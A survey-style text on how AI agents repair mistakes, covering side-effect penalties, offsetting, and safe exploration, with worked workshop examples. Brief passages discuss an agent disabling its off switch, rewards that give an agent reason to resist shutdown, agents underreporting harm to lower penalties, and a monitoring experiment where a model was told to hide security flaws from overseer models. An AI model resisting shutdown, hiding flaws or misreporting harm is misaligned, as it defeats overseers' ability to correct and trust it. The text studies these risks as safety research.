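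*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents deal with lost confirmations. It used 2,880 pairs of runs across 12 simulated office tasks, with one run in each pair normal and the other missing a confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. In the pairs where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7 per cent of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53.3 per cent of all their runs. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better, with duplicates in 58.4 per cent.

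A request identity can prevent duplicate actions. The agent's software attaches an identifier to each request and reuses it for any retry, so a server that has already handled the request does not repeat the action. This works only if the server keeps track of identifiers, and servers did so in just three of the 12 tasks. In those three, the Llama models always recovered and never duplicated an action, but across all 12 tasks the share of runs with duplicates fell only to 45.4 per cent. When Sah and colleagues added server support to every task and retested the two newer models, recovery rose from 33.2 to 97.2 per cent, with no duplicates.

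The software must also detect when two requests are the same. Sah and colleagues calculate the identifier from the task and the details of the request, so two intentional payments of the same amount to the same person would count as one. Conversely, if an agent restarts and words an email slightly differently, the new version would get a new identifier and the guest would receive both. Saving the identifier and the exact request before the first attempt avoids both problems, as long as each intended action gets its own identifier.

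If a server doesn't support request identifiers, the agent can check whether the action went through before trying again. On four tasks, checking raised the newer models' recovery rate from 43 to 75 per cent. It helped less when the fault came in the middle of a change. It rescued 26 per cent of those runs, all from a single task, while retrying and request identifiers rescued none. In one of the other tasks, an interrupted operation had left a lock on the files, and the agent had no way to clear it. For cases where the agent can neither use identifiers nor check the outcome, *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that the software mark the outcome as unknown and refuse to repeat the action automatically.

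Repairs need the same protection against running twice. A saga keeps retrying a compensation until it succeeds, so a refund whose confirmation gets lost could go out twice. RAC could also repeat an action, because it starts recovery by retrying the failed call.

### What the tests cover

Most of these results concern systems under the operator's control, or simulations of outside parties.

| Test | Agent's context | Systems the operator controls | Outside parties |
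|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM and RAC | Not restored; RAC adds a report | Simulated schedules | Simulated bookings and customer accounts |
| STRATUS | Not restored | Cloud services in test problems | Not covered |
| Zhai and colleagues | Cut back to an earlier point | Simulated drafts | Simulated emails, bookings and payments |
| TaskVM | Not the aim of the rollback | Records in test applications | No real recipients |
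| UndoBench | Not restored | Test databases and files | Simulated payments and messages |

In simulated tests, an airline always cancels a booking when it receives the right command, and a guest who was given the wrong date never buys a train ticket for that day. The tests therefore measure whether an agent can choose and carry out a repair, but they show very little about the lasting effects of the mistake.

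Researchers have studied repair even less in agents' long-term memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions that depended on the stored information, while 269 dealt with retrieving it. None measured how often recovery succeeds, or what resources it takes, after the stored information has become corrupted. The 435 works are a sample and include surveys and benchmarks, which would not be expected to offer rollback. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so they are unlikely to have missed a large body of it.

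Mistakes in memory are hard to repair because they can affect many later actions. If the workshop agent saves the wrong date, it may use that date weeks later to book a photographer and order catering. Correcting the saved date doesn't correct the booking or the order. The agent needs a log of which stored information it used for each action to find them.

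## What should a side-effect penalty charge for damage that is repaired?

An agent that repairs its mistakes well may still make too many of them. Developers who train an agent with rewards can discourage mistakes by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever it causes an unwanted change. They must then decide how much of the penalty should remain after the agent repairs the damage. The agent has little reason to avoid the mistake if a repair cancels the whole penalty, but it has no reason to make the repair if doing so cancels none of it.

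A deduction of this kind, called an impact measure, penalizes an agent according to how much its actions change the world beyond what its task needs. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, which usually represents the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. In this model, the agent's actions move it between states with given probabilities and rewards.

### A baseline and a measure of deviation

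Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide an impact measure into two parts. The baseline is the state with which the measure compares the actual one, and the deviation is a number for how far apart the two are. At each step the agent receives

*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *b*)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state after the agent's action, *b* is the baseline state, *d* is the deviation between them, and *β* is a weight that the designer chooses.

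A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions. A ban would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

There are three common baselines:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
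- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

A penalty that uses the starting-state baseline counts every change against the agent, including changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner. The agent took the sushi off the belt when this baseline was combined with either of two more sensitive deviation measures, described below, because the diner's meal would have counted as a change. An office agent with the same baseline would have a reason to reverse its colleagues' edits. The two inaction baselines avoid this problem because the diner eats the sushi in those baselines too.

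### Counting the steps back

The simplest deviation measure asks how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[*γᴺ*]

Here *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, *γ* is a per-step discount factor of at most 1, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at *y* and 0 if it can never get there.

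The measure 1 − *R*(*s*; *b*) then gives the difficulty of returning to the baseline. Its serious flaw is that any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

Relative reachability corrects this by considering every state the agent might want to reach:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

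The sum runs over all states *x* in the set *S*, and |*S*| is the number of states. Each term is how much less reachable *x* is than in the baseline, or zero if *x* is more reachable. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

The baseline state has a reachability of 1 from itself. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the penalty term for that state is 1 − 0.95ᴺ if the agent needs *N* steps to get back to it.

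| Way back | Loss with a discount of 0.95 | Loss without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ten steps | 0.40 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

### The price of a wrong email

Suppose the workshop agent has emailed the wrong date and can correct it in two steps, by writing and sending a second email. If the model tracks only which date the guests now have, the correction restores the earlier state, and that state's penalty term is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

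No other state's term can be higher, because the agent can always send the correction first and then go wherever it could have gone before, so every state is at most two steps further away. The average therefore cannot exceed 0.0975, whether 2 people read the wrong date or 200. Relative reachability distinguishes small damage from large when the damage is permanent, but if the damage is repairable in *N* steps in the model, the penalty is at most 1 − *γᴺ*, however many people are affected.

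The number of steps can also depend on details unrelated to harm. If the agent had no mailing list and had to send 200 separate corrections, returning to the baseline state would take 201 steps and that state's term would be almost 1, even though the guests would be no worse off than before, apart from a slight delay.

Without discounting, the penalty for sending the wrong email is zero, even if the agent never sends the correction, because the measure depends only on whether a correction is still possible.

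The penalty also omits fees. Returning the speaker's 400-euro ticket and releasing the room each take one step, so a model that leaves out money gives both a penalty of about 0.05, even though the organiser loses 60 euros on the ticket and nothing on the room. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the time it takes to reach a state but not what the agent gives up on the way. They suggest adding a term for such losses and giving more weight to the states that people care about most.

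*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives an example of what can happen without such weights. An AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty never makes the harmless reaction the better choice, and a high enough penalty leads the system to shut the plant down.

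### Attainable utility and future tasks

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each representing a goal the agent might have had instead of its actual task. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

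where *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect under the *i*th auxiliary function after taking action *a*, with later rewards discounted, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent then tries to maximise

*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

Scale(*s*) is the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and *λ* plays the same role as *β*. Suppose the agent could earn 10 and 8 under two auxiliary functions if it did nothing, or 7 and 9 if it acted. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 18. With *λ* at 0.67, the value in most of Turner and colleagues' tests, acting lowers the agent's reward by about 0.15.

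This method, attainable utility preservation, can account for fees if one of the auxiliary functions rewards money, since losing 60 euros lowers that function's value more than losing 6. The auxiliary functions need not be well chosen, at least in simple settings. Five randomly generated ones were enough to prevent side effects in Turner and colleagues' small simulated worlds.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it includes the extra 1 under the second function. Turner and colleagues chose this rule because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

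Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. Instead of deducting a penalty, they add a reward for the future tasks that remain possible:

*β* × *D* × Σ *F*(*i*) × *Vᵢ*

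*F*(*i*) is the probability of future task *i*, and *D* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − *γ* before then. If actions are deterministic, *Vᵢ* is the smaller of *γⁿ* and *γᵐ*, where *n* is the number of steps the task would take from the agent's state and *m* is the number from the baseline state. The agent therefore gains nothing by making a future task easier than it would be from the baseline state, which removes the reason to take the diner's sushi. If there is one task for reaching each state and all tasks are equally likely, the incentives are the same as those of relative reachability.

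The 2020 experiments compared this reward with a simpler one for keeping the starting state reachable. The simpler reward failed whenever the task required an irreversible action, because the agent lost the reward by taking that action and then did nothing to avoid other side effects. The future-task agent caused no side effects in any of the three worlds where an exact calculation was feasible. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent caused an average of 1.04 side effects per run in the largest world, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

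All three measures depend on what the agent can still do. Naiff and Goel (2023) make this point about relative reachability and attainable utility in *Low-impact agency*. If a guest has bought a train ticket for the wrong day, the agent can still carry out most future tasks as well as before. The lost fare lowers the agent's score only if the designer included a goal that depends on the guest's money.

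### The rescued vase

An agent can also reduce its penalty by cancelling its own earlier effects, which is called offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) tested for this with a vase that breaks if it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. The agent has 20 steps and earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. It should then leave the vase off, but some agents put it back after collecting the reward.

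| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Stays safe | Put back | Stays safe |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Stays safe | Stays safe | Stays safe |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Stays safe | Put back | Stays safe |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses and gains | Stays safe | Put back | Stays safe |
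| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Stays safe | Stays safe | Stays safe |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses and gains | Stays safe | Put back | Stays safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Stays safe | Mixed | Stays safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses and gains | Stays safe | Put back | Stays safe |

If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. After the rescue, a state with a broken vase is still a few steps away, whereas in the inaction baseline the vase is already broken. A discounted reachability measure counts this delay as a loss and penalises the agent at every step until it lets the vase break. Without discounting there is no loss, because the agent could still break the vase at any time. A measure that also counts gains in reachability penalises the rescue even without discounting, because more states are reachable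 with an intact vase than with a broken one.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 on this task, so the penalty caused the kind of damage it was supposed to prevent. In a similar test by Turner and colleagues, attainable utility preservation failed with the inaction baseline and passed with the stepwise baseline.

The same thing could happen at the workshop. Suppose a colleague has sent the guests the wrong date, and the agent earns a reward for correcting it. If the agent had done nothing, the guests would still have the wrong date, so with an inaction baseline the agent could collect its reward and then lower its penalty by sending out the wrong date again.

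### The open door

The stepwise baseline prevents this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase and would receive another for putting it back. To catch delayed damage, the method also predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing after the action and compares this with what would have happened without the action.

However, the stepwise baseline also removes the incentive to clean up. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent has to go to the shop, so it opens the front door. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds nothing to the penalty.

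Closing the door can even increase the penalty if the measure counts gains, as attainable utility preservation does. Closing it saves the vase, which is a change compared with doing nothing. The measure would then penalize the agent once for causing the danger and again for removing it.

The email with the wrong date illustrates the difference. Suppose *β* is 1 and only the term for the state in which the guests have the right date matters. With the inaction baseline, the agent's penalty is about 0.10 for every step that the wrong date stands. If it writes and sends a correction at once, the penalty is 0.10 and then 0.05, or 0.15 in total. If it waits 20 steps first, the total is about 2.10. With the stepwise baseline and relative reachability, the penalty is about 0.10 when the agent sends the wrong date, and nothing more if it never sends a correction.

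Designers therefore have to choose between a baseline that rewards every kind of offsetting and one that rewards none. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. If an agent driving a car does nothing on a bend, the car crashes, so by that standard spilling coffee over the seats does no extra damage. The stepwise baseline never penalizes the agent for stopping, even halfway through a series of compensations that it ought to finish.

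### Which repairs should the agent make?

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) propose keeping the inaction baseline and preventing the bad kind of offsetting through the task reward. The designer would reward the agent for every step in which the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt. Putting the vase back would then end the reward. They argue that this is a reasonable demand on the designer, who has to specify what the task is meant to achieve but not everything that might go wrong.

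Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of the states it is rewarded for maintaining. Many tasks have no clear point of completion after which these rewards could begin. And an agent that receives a reward for every step after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

They suggest instead using a diagram of what causes what, in which the consequences of reaching the goal are the effects that follow from it. The agent should leave those in place but may offset its other effects. Taking the vase off the belt was the goal, and the vase survives as a result, so the agent must not then break it. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent may close it.

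This fits both examples, but a consequence of the goal can also be harmful. Suppose the workshop agent's goal is to register 200 guests, and registration automatically adds them to the venue's advertising list. The organiser would presumably want the agent to remove them from the list, but under the test the agent should leave them on it, because being added follows from the goal. Lindner and colleagues also don't settle how to apply the test to tasks without a distinct goal state.

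Naiff and Goel consider a compromise based on time, in which the agent plans several steps together and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. The agent then has a reason to close the door before it leaves, but no reason to reverse something it did months ago, which other people's plans may now depend on. If the workshop moved to a new room in March and guests booked nearby hotels, moving it back in May would do more harm than good. The drawback is that the agent has no incentive to repair a mistake discovered after the period ends.

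### Four ways to charge for a compensable action

Even with a good baseline, the designer has to decide how much to penalize a mistake that the agent has compensated for. The main options are to apply no penalty once the agent has made the repair, to penalize the repair cost, to penalize the repair cost plus the lasting effects, or to apply the penalty when the agent acts, whatever happens later.

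Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the date in the workshop email is wrong. Stopping to check would reduce the agent's reward by the equivalent of 5 euros. If the date is wrong and nobody corrects it, 30 guests each waste 40 euros on train tickets, 1,200 euros in total. A prompt correction takes 20 euros' worth of staff time, but three guests have already bought their tickets, so 120 euros of lasting effects remain. Under the first three options, the agent's penalty is the full 1,200 euros if it leaves the mistake uncorrected.

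| What the agent pays for | Cost of a corrected mistake | Expected cost of not checking | Does it check first? | Does it correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing once repaired | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Repair cost | 20 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Repair cost and lasting effects | 140 | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Sending an unchecked email | 14, paid in advance | 14 | Yes | No reason to |

A penalty that drops to zero once the damage is repaired gives an agent a strong reason to clean up but no reason to be careful. The agent could hold rooms at ten venues and release nine, and its score would not reflect the customers those venues turned away in the meantime. STRATUS judges its attempts to repair cloud services by a similar standard.

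A designer can accidentally create a penalty that ignores repaired damage. Naiff and Goel describe a measure that adds to the penalty when deviation from the baseline increases and subtracts from it when deviation decreases. Over a whole task, these changes cancel out, so the total depends only on how far the final state is from the baseline. The agent can therefore cause any amount of damage along the way without a net penalty, as long as it restores everything by the end.

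**Charging the repair cost** makes the agent choose cheap repairs over expensive ones, but the agent still takes too many risks when the repair is cheap and the lasting effects are large. In the example, it compares an expected repair cost of 2 euros with the 5 euros for checking, and sends the email unchecked. The charge for an uncorrected mistake also has to be higher than the repair cost, because an agent charged only for repairs would do best to make none.

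**Charging for lasting effects as well** makes the agent's costs match the total cost to everyone. The agent then checks the date when the risk is one in ten. If the risk fell to one in fifty, it would send the email unchecked, because the expected loss would be only 2.80 euros. However, somebody has to estimate the lasting effects. If the charge depends on the harm the agent reports, the agent gains by not asking the guests whether they have bought tickets. Basing the estimate on the number of recipients would avoid this. Whether anything can offset some harms, such as a leaked medical record, is also a moral question.

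**Charging when the agent acts** avoids waiting for the consequences, and the agent gains nothing by hiding them. The 14 euros in the table are the expected cost of an unchecked email if somebody corrects any mistake, but the charge gives the agent no reason to correct one. The designer can fix this with a deposit: the agent would pay 1,200 euros as soon as the wrong email went out and get 1,060 back for a prompt correction. Its net charge would be 140 euros, the same as under the third option. The refund must never exceed the deposit, or the agent could profit by making mistakes and repairing them.

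### Penalties for language-model agents

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is possible in a small simulated world but not for an agent with access to email and a web browser. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in tests rather than through penalties of this kind. Two papers from 2026 do use penalties, and both apply them when the agent acts.

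Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation by replacing the auxiliary reward functions with scores from other language models. Each of these overseers rates the proposed action and a cautious alternative. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratings, and the agent takes the action with the highest value after deducting *λ* times the penalty. The method then adjusts *λ* after each action:

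new *λ* = *λ* + *η* × (*ℓ* − *α*)

where *ℓ* is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it did not, *α* is the rate of violations the designer will tolerate, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment.

The test used 300 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it was told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. With a target of 5 per cent, the method chose a flawed solution in 5.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 55 per cent when the most thorough solution was always chosen. It solved 14.3 per cent of the tasks, compared with 29 per cent for the most thorough solutions and 12 per cent for the most cautious, so it lost most of the benefit of the thorough solutions.

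The experiment did not involve repairs, which could cause two problems for the method. Because the penalty uses absolute differences, it penalizes a correction that the overseers rate far above the cautious alternative as heavily as an action they rate equally far below it. Someone must also decide whether a repaired mistake counts as a violation. With *η* at 0.3 and *α* at 0.05, as in the programming test, a violation raises *λ* by 0.285 and a clean action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 clean actions to offset one violation. If repaired mistakes count as clean, each one makes the agent slightly less cautious.

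In *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), a program checks each action during training against fixed rules, such as a ban on deleting a database, and penalises any action that breaks one, whether or not the task succeeds. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, a small model trained this way averaged 0.66 harmful actions per task, compared with 3.71 for one rewarded only for the outcome. It also took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive. Both models completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the result may not carry over to more capable ones.

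When Li and Shi used a penalty without any reward for success, the agents learned to do nothing. Their method also gives credit for good conduct, such as checking a required condition before acting. A designer could extend this credit to repairs, but the credit for restoring a deleted file would have to be smaller than the penalty for deleting it.

Other systems, like Kang and colleagues' program with its scores, consider reversibility before each action without training the model. *CASEL* (2026) keeps an action's class separate from its estimated damage and uses the class to decide how the agent may proceed. The agent can try a reversible change in a sandbox, a separate copy where mistakes do no harm, whereas compensable and irreversible actions can require approval. This avoids expressing "compensable" as a number, but the system still needs an estimate of the damage to judge how risky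 the action is.

Researchers who test agents must also decide whether to count damage that is repaired. Many tests check only the final state, so they ignore mistakes that the agent has reversed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead counts every change to emails, calendars and support tickets that the user did not authorise. Across 2,211 runs with 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 15.2 per cent contained at least one unauthorised change. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8 per cent. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected somebody outside the organisation.

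Under this rule, an agent that forwards the wrong email and then sends an apology has made two unauthorised changes instead of one. That is sensible for counting how often agents overstep their instructions, but it would make an agent that cleans up look worse than one that doesn't. A test could avoid this by reporting unauthorised changes and the damage left at the end separately.

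## How should an agent explore when its mistakes can be repaired but not erased?

A side-effect penalty discourages an agent from causing damage it can foresee, but an agent that is still learning has to try actions whose effects it doesn't yet know, and some will be mistakes. Researchers in safe exploration, who study how an agent can learn without causing unacceptable harm, have often asked whether the agent can return to its earlier state. This criterion distinguishes fatal mistakes from repairable ones but ignores the harm that repairable ones cause. It would be better to limit the total harm from repairable mistakes and the probability of a fatal one.

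### Why learning guarantees assume a way back

Suppose the workshop agent knows one caterer that is usually on time and four it has never used. If it always orders from the first, it will never find out whether another is better. Learning algorithms therefore give the agent a reason to try unfamiliar actions. R-MAX, for example, adds a bonus equal to the highest possible reward to any action whose results the agent does not yet know well.

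Researchers can prove that some exploring agents eventually do nearly as well as possible. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that these proofs usually assume the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. An early mistake then does limited harm, and the agent has unlimited time to make up for it. The assumption fails for most physical systems. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot recover on its own, so it learns nothing more.

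Other proofs assume that somebody returns the agent to its starting point after each attempt. Work that makes neither assumption tends to need other knowledge. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) presents learning methods for environments with regions that an agent can enter but never leave. The methods require a map of which states can follow which, so the agent knows from the start which steps are one-way.

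### Keeping the chance of return high

Moldovan and Abbeel accept a small risk of getting stuck, because hardly any real system can rule out an unlucky run of events. Their agent starts from a home state *s₀* and explores. At some unpredictable moment the operator recalls it, perhaps because fuel is running low, and it switches to a policy for returning home. Exploration is *δ*-safe if some return policy satisfies

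Pr(the agent gets back to *s₀*) ≥ *δ*

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings, so being sure that a way back exists isn't enough. In one of their examples, the way back runs through one of two places, which the agent considers equally likely. If a wrong turn is final, the agent has only an even chance of getting back.

A list of forbidden states cannot provide the same protection, because the danger can depend on how often the agent visits a state. For example, a step with a small risk may be acceptable once but not if the agent repeats it a thousand times.

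Deciding whether a *δ*-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. Their program first finds the best way home from each state, with a cautious estimate of its chance of success. It then chooses the most informative exploration that keeps the overall estimate above *δ*. But in one small test, this caution led the method to overestimate the risk of getting stuck by a factor of two.

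A simulated rover used the method to explore two square kilometres of Mars. With *δ* at 0.98, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain as a rover with no safety rule, which soon got stuck in a crater. Lowering *δ* to 0.70 then increased the information gained almost fivefold. With *δ* at 1, safe exploration was impossible.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use a stricter rule. Their agent enters a new state only if the state is itself safe, the agent can reach it from states it already trusts, and it can return to those states by passing only through safe ones. The agent starts with a small set of trusted states and enlarges the set as it learns. It judges unvisited states using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a quantity between measured points and gives a margin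 of error.

"Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes" (Turchetta et al., 2016) proves that, with high probability, its agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that the agent knows where every move leads and that safety changes gradually between similar states. The second assumption lets the agent learn about a cliff from nearby states, without stepping off it. That assumption often fails in office work, where an email with the wrong date may differ from the right one by a single digit.

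In a simulation on a smaller patch of Mars, the rover explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater. A version that avoided steep slopes but didn't check whether it could get back soon reached a place with no safe path onwards. These runs used a less cautious margin of error than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not cover them.

### Learning to reset

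Both methods start with a lot of knowledge about how the agent moves. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the agent instead learns the way back by practice. It learns a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that returns everything to the start, and it alternates between them.

Before the agent takes an action *a* in state *s*, the software checks *Q*(*s*, *a*), the reward the reset policy is expected to earn afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated probability that a reset will work. When this value is below a threshold *Q*min, the agent skips the action and resets at once. As the reset policy improves, the agent can explore further.

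If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the software triggers a hard reset, in which a person restores the starting state by hand. The agent cannot avoid hard resets entirely, because it learns that a state is dangerous only by getting stuck in that state or a similar one.

| Simulated task | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid | Raise *Q*min from 0 to 0.4 | 78 per cent fewer hard resets, with little effect on the time needed |
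| Pushing a puck | Learn to reset, instead of a hard reset after every attempt | The same reward in the end, with half as many hard resets |
| Pushing a puck | Allow four attempts at a reset instead of one | Hard resets fall by a factor of 2.5, and reward by less than a quarter |
| Running along a cliff | Learn to reset, instead of a hard reset after every attempt | About a tenth as many hard resets, and a higher reward |

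Resetting also helped the agent learn. In a task of catching a ball in a cup, an agent without a reset policy kept the ball in the cup after catching it, and never learned to catch it from below. The agent with a reset policy kept dropping the ball and practising.

Later systems have relied more on planning. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) describes MoReFree, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and alternates between attempting the task, resetting itself and exploring. People reset it only once, at the start of training.

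Learning without resets still fails badly when some mistakes are final. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) provides simulated tasks with a setting, from 0 to 1, that controls how easily the agent can get permanently stuck. To check whether a state is a dead end, the software saves the simulation, tries various ways of recovering, and then restores the saved copy. In one task, a robot arm moves objects around a table, and a higher setting puts the goal nearer the edge. Agents that learned without resets left the object out of reach in 10 per cent of test runs at the lowest setting and 95 per cent at the highest.

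Methods designed to avoid this did little better. In a navigation task at the highest setting, Leave No Trace got stuck in nearly every run. MoReFree also got stuck while exploring, although its final policy avoided the trap.

### What a way back leaves out

Shaik and Venkataraman also ran the robot-arm test with a shelf just below the edge of the table, within the arm's reach. Objects fell off as often as before, but the arm could always pick them up, and the failure rate dropped to zero. This is good evidence that the dead ends caused the failures. But an agent could knock a cup onto the shelf in every trial and still get a perfect score for recoverability.

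Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Their method treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of hard reset its own penalty, but did not test this. They also use "irreversible" as broadly as planning theorists do, so the term covers the out-of-reach block even though a person can repair that mistake by taking the time to fetch it.

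The return criterion also handles repeated compensable mistakes poorly. Suppose the workshop agent sometimes books the wrong room, and changing the booking costs 5 euros. As with the speaker's ticket, the mistake counts as reversible only if the model leaves out money. If it does, the rule allows the agent to book any number of wrong rooms, but if the model includes money, the rule forbids the agent to book at all. Neither model allows the useful policy, which is to make some mistakes but not too many.

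Moldovan and Abbeel mention that a designer could require the agent to return within a fixed number of steps. This would rule out very slow repairs, but the agent could still make any number of quick ones.

### Capping the total cost

A constrained Markov decision process has a cost as well as a reward for each action. The agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ *r*] subject to E[Σ *c*] ≤ *B*

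where *r* is the reward at each step, *c* is the cost and *B* is the budget, with E again standing for the average. If *c* is the repair cost plus an estimate of the lasting effects, every wrong booking uses up some of the budget. The agent can spend the budget on the mistakes that teach it most, and it has a reason to choose experiments that are cheap to put right. A penalty charges for each mistake but sets no limit on the total, so an agent with enough to gain will keep paying.

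The same mathematics can also limit a probability, because a probability is the average of a number that is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. Moldovan and Abbeel in fact solve the second half of their problem as a constrained Markov decision process, with the chance of getting home in place of a cost. A designer can therefore set two limits at once:

- **Compensable errors:** the expected total of repair costs and lasting effects is at most *B*.
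- **Irreversible errors:** the probability of making even one is at most *p*.

### A thousand trials

Suppose the workshop agent handles 1,000 requests. In each one it has a probability of 0.2 of booking the wrong room, at a repair cost of 5 euros. It also has a probability of 0.001 of making a fatal error, such as deleting the only copy of records that the whole project depends on. If the trials are independent and all 1,000 take place, the expected repair cost is

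1,000 × 0.2 × 5 = 1,000 euros

The actual total will nearly always be close to this, between about 880 and 1,120 euros in 95 per cent of cases. The probability of at least one fatal error is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

| Trials | Expected repair cost | Chance of at least one fatal error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 euros | 10 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1,000 euros | 63 per cent |
| 10,000 | 10,000 euros | Over 99.99 per cent |

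Repairs cost 1 euro per trial however long the agent works, so an organiser who gains more than 1 euro from each request can continue indefinitely. But the fatal error will eventually end the project unless the agent learns to avoid it.

Swapping the two limits would not work. The chance of at least one wrong booking is already 89 per cent after ten trials, so a strict cap on that probability would stop the agent before it had learned anything. A cost cap would require a price for the fatal error. At 1,000 euros, the fatal error adds 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 euro to the expected cost of each trial, the same as wrong bookings do, so the two count equally toward the cap. Without a price, the fatal error even makes it easier for the agent to stay within its budget. If the error ends the project, the agent handles only about 630 requests on average and spends about 630 euros on repairs.

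### Objections to the two caps

A cap on expected cost limits only the average, so the actual cost can be much higher if mistakes are linked. If the agent has a 20 per cent chance of misreading the venue's calendar and booking the wrong room all 1,000 times, the expected cost is still 1,000 euros, but the organiser pays either nothing or 5,000. Stopping the agent once its running total of costs reaches the budget would prevent the larger loss, as long as somebody notices the mistakes in time.

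The cap also doesn't control how losses are distributed. With a budget of 1,000 euros, 200 people could lose 5 euros each, or one person could lose the full 1,000. Repairs can also become less effective when repeated. Guests who have received ten corrections may ignore the eleventh, and a venue may stop taking bookings from an agent that keeps changing them. The designer could treat such a loss of trust as an irreversible error whose probability rises with each repair.

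The cap on probability is harder to apply because it requires knowing the probability. To keep the chance of a fatal error over 1,000 trials below 1 per cent, the risk in each trial must be no more than about 1 in 100,000. Confirming this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 test trials without a fatal error. Nobody can run those tests on the only copy of the records, though a realistic simulation might be adequate.

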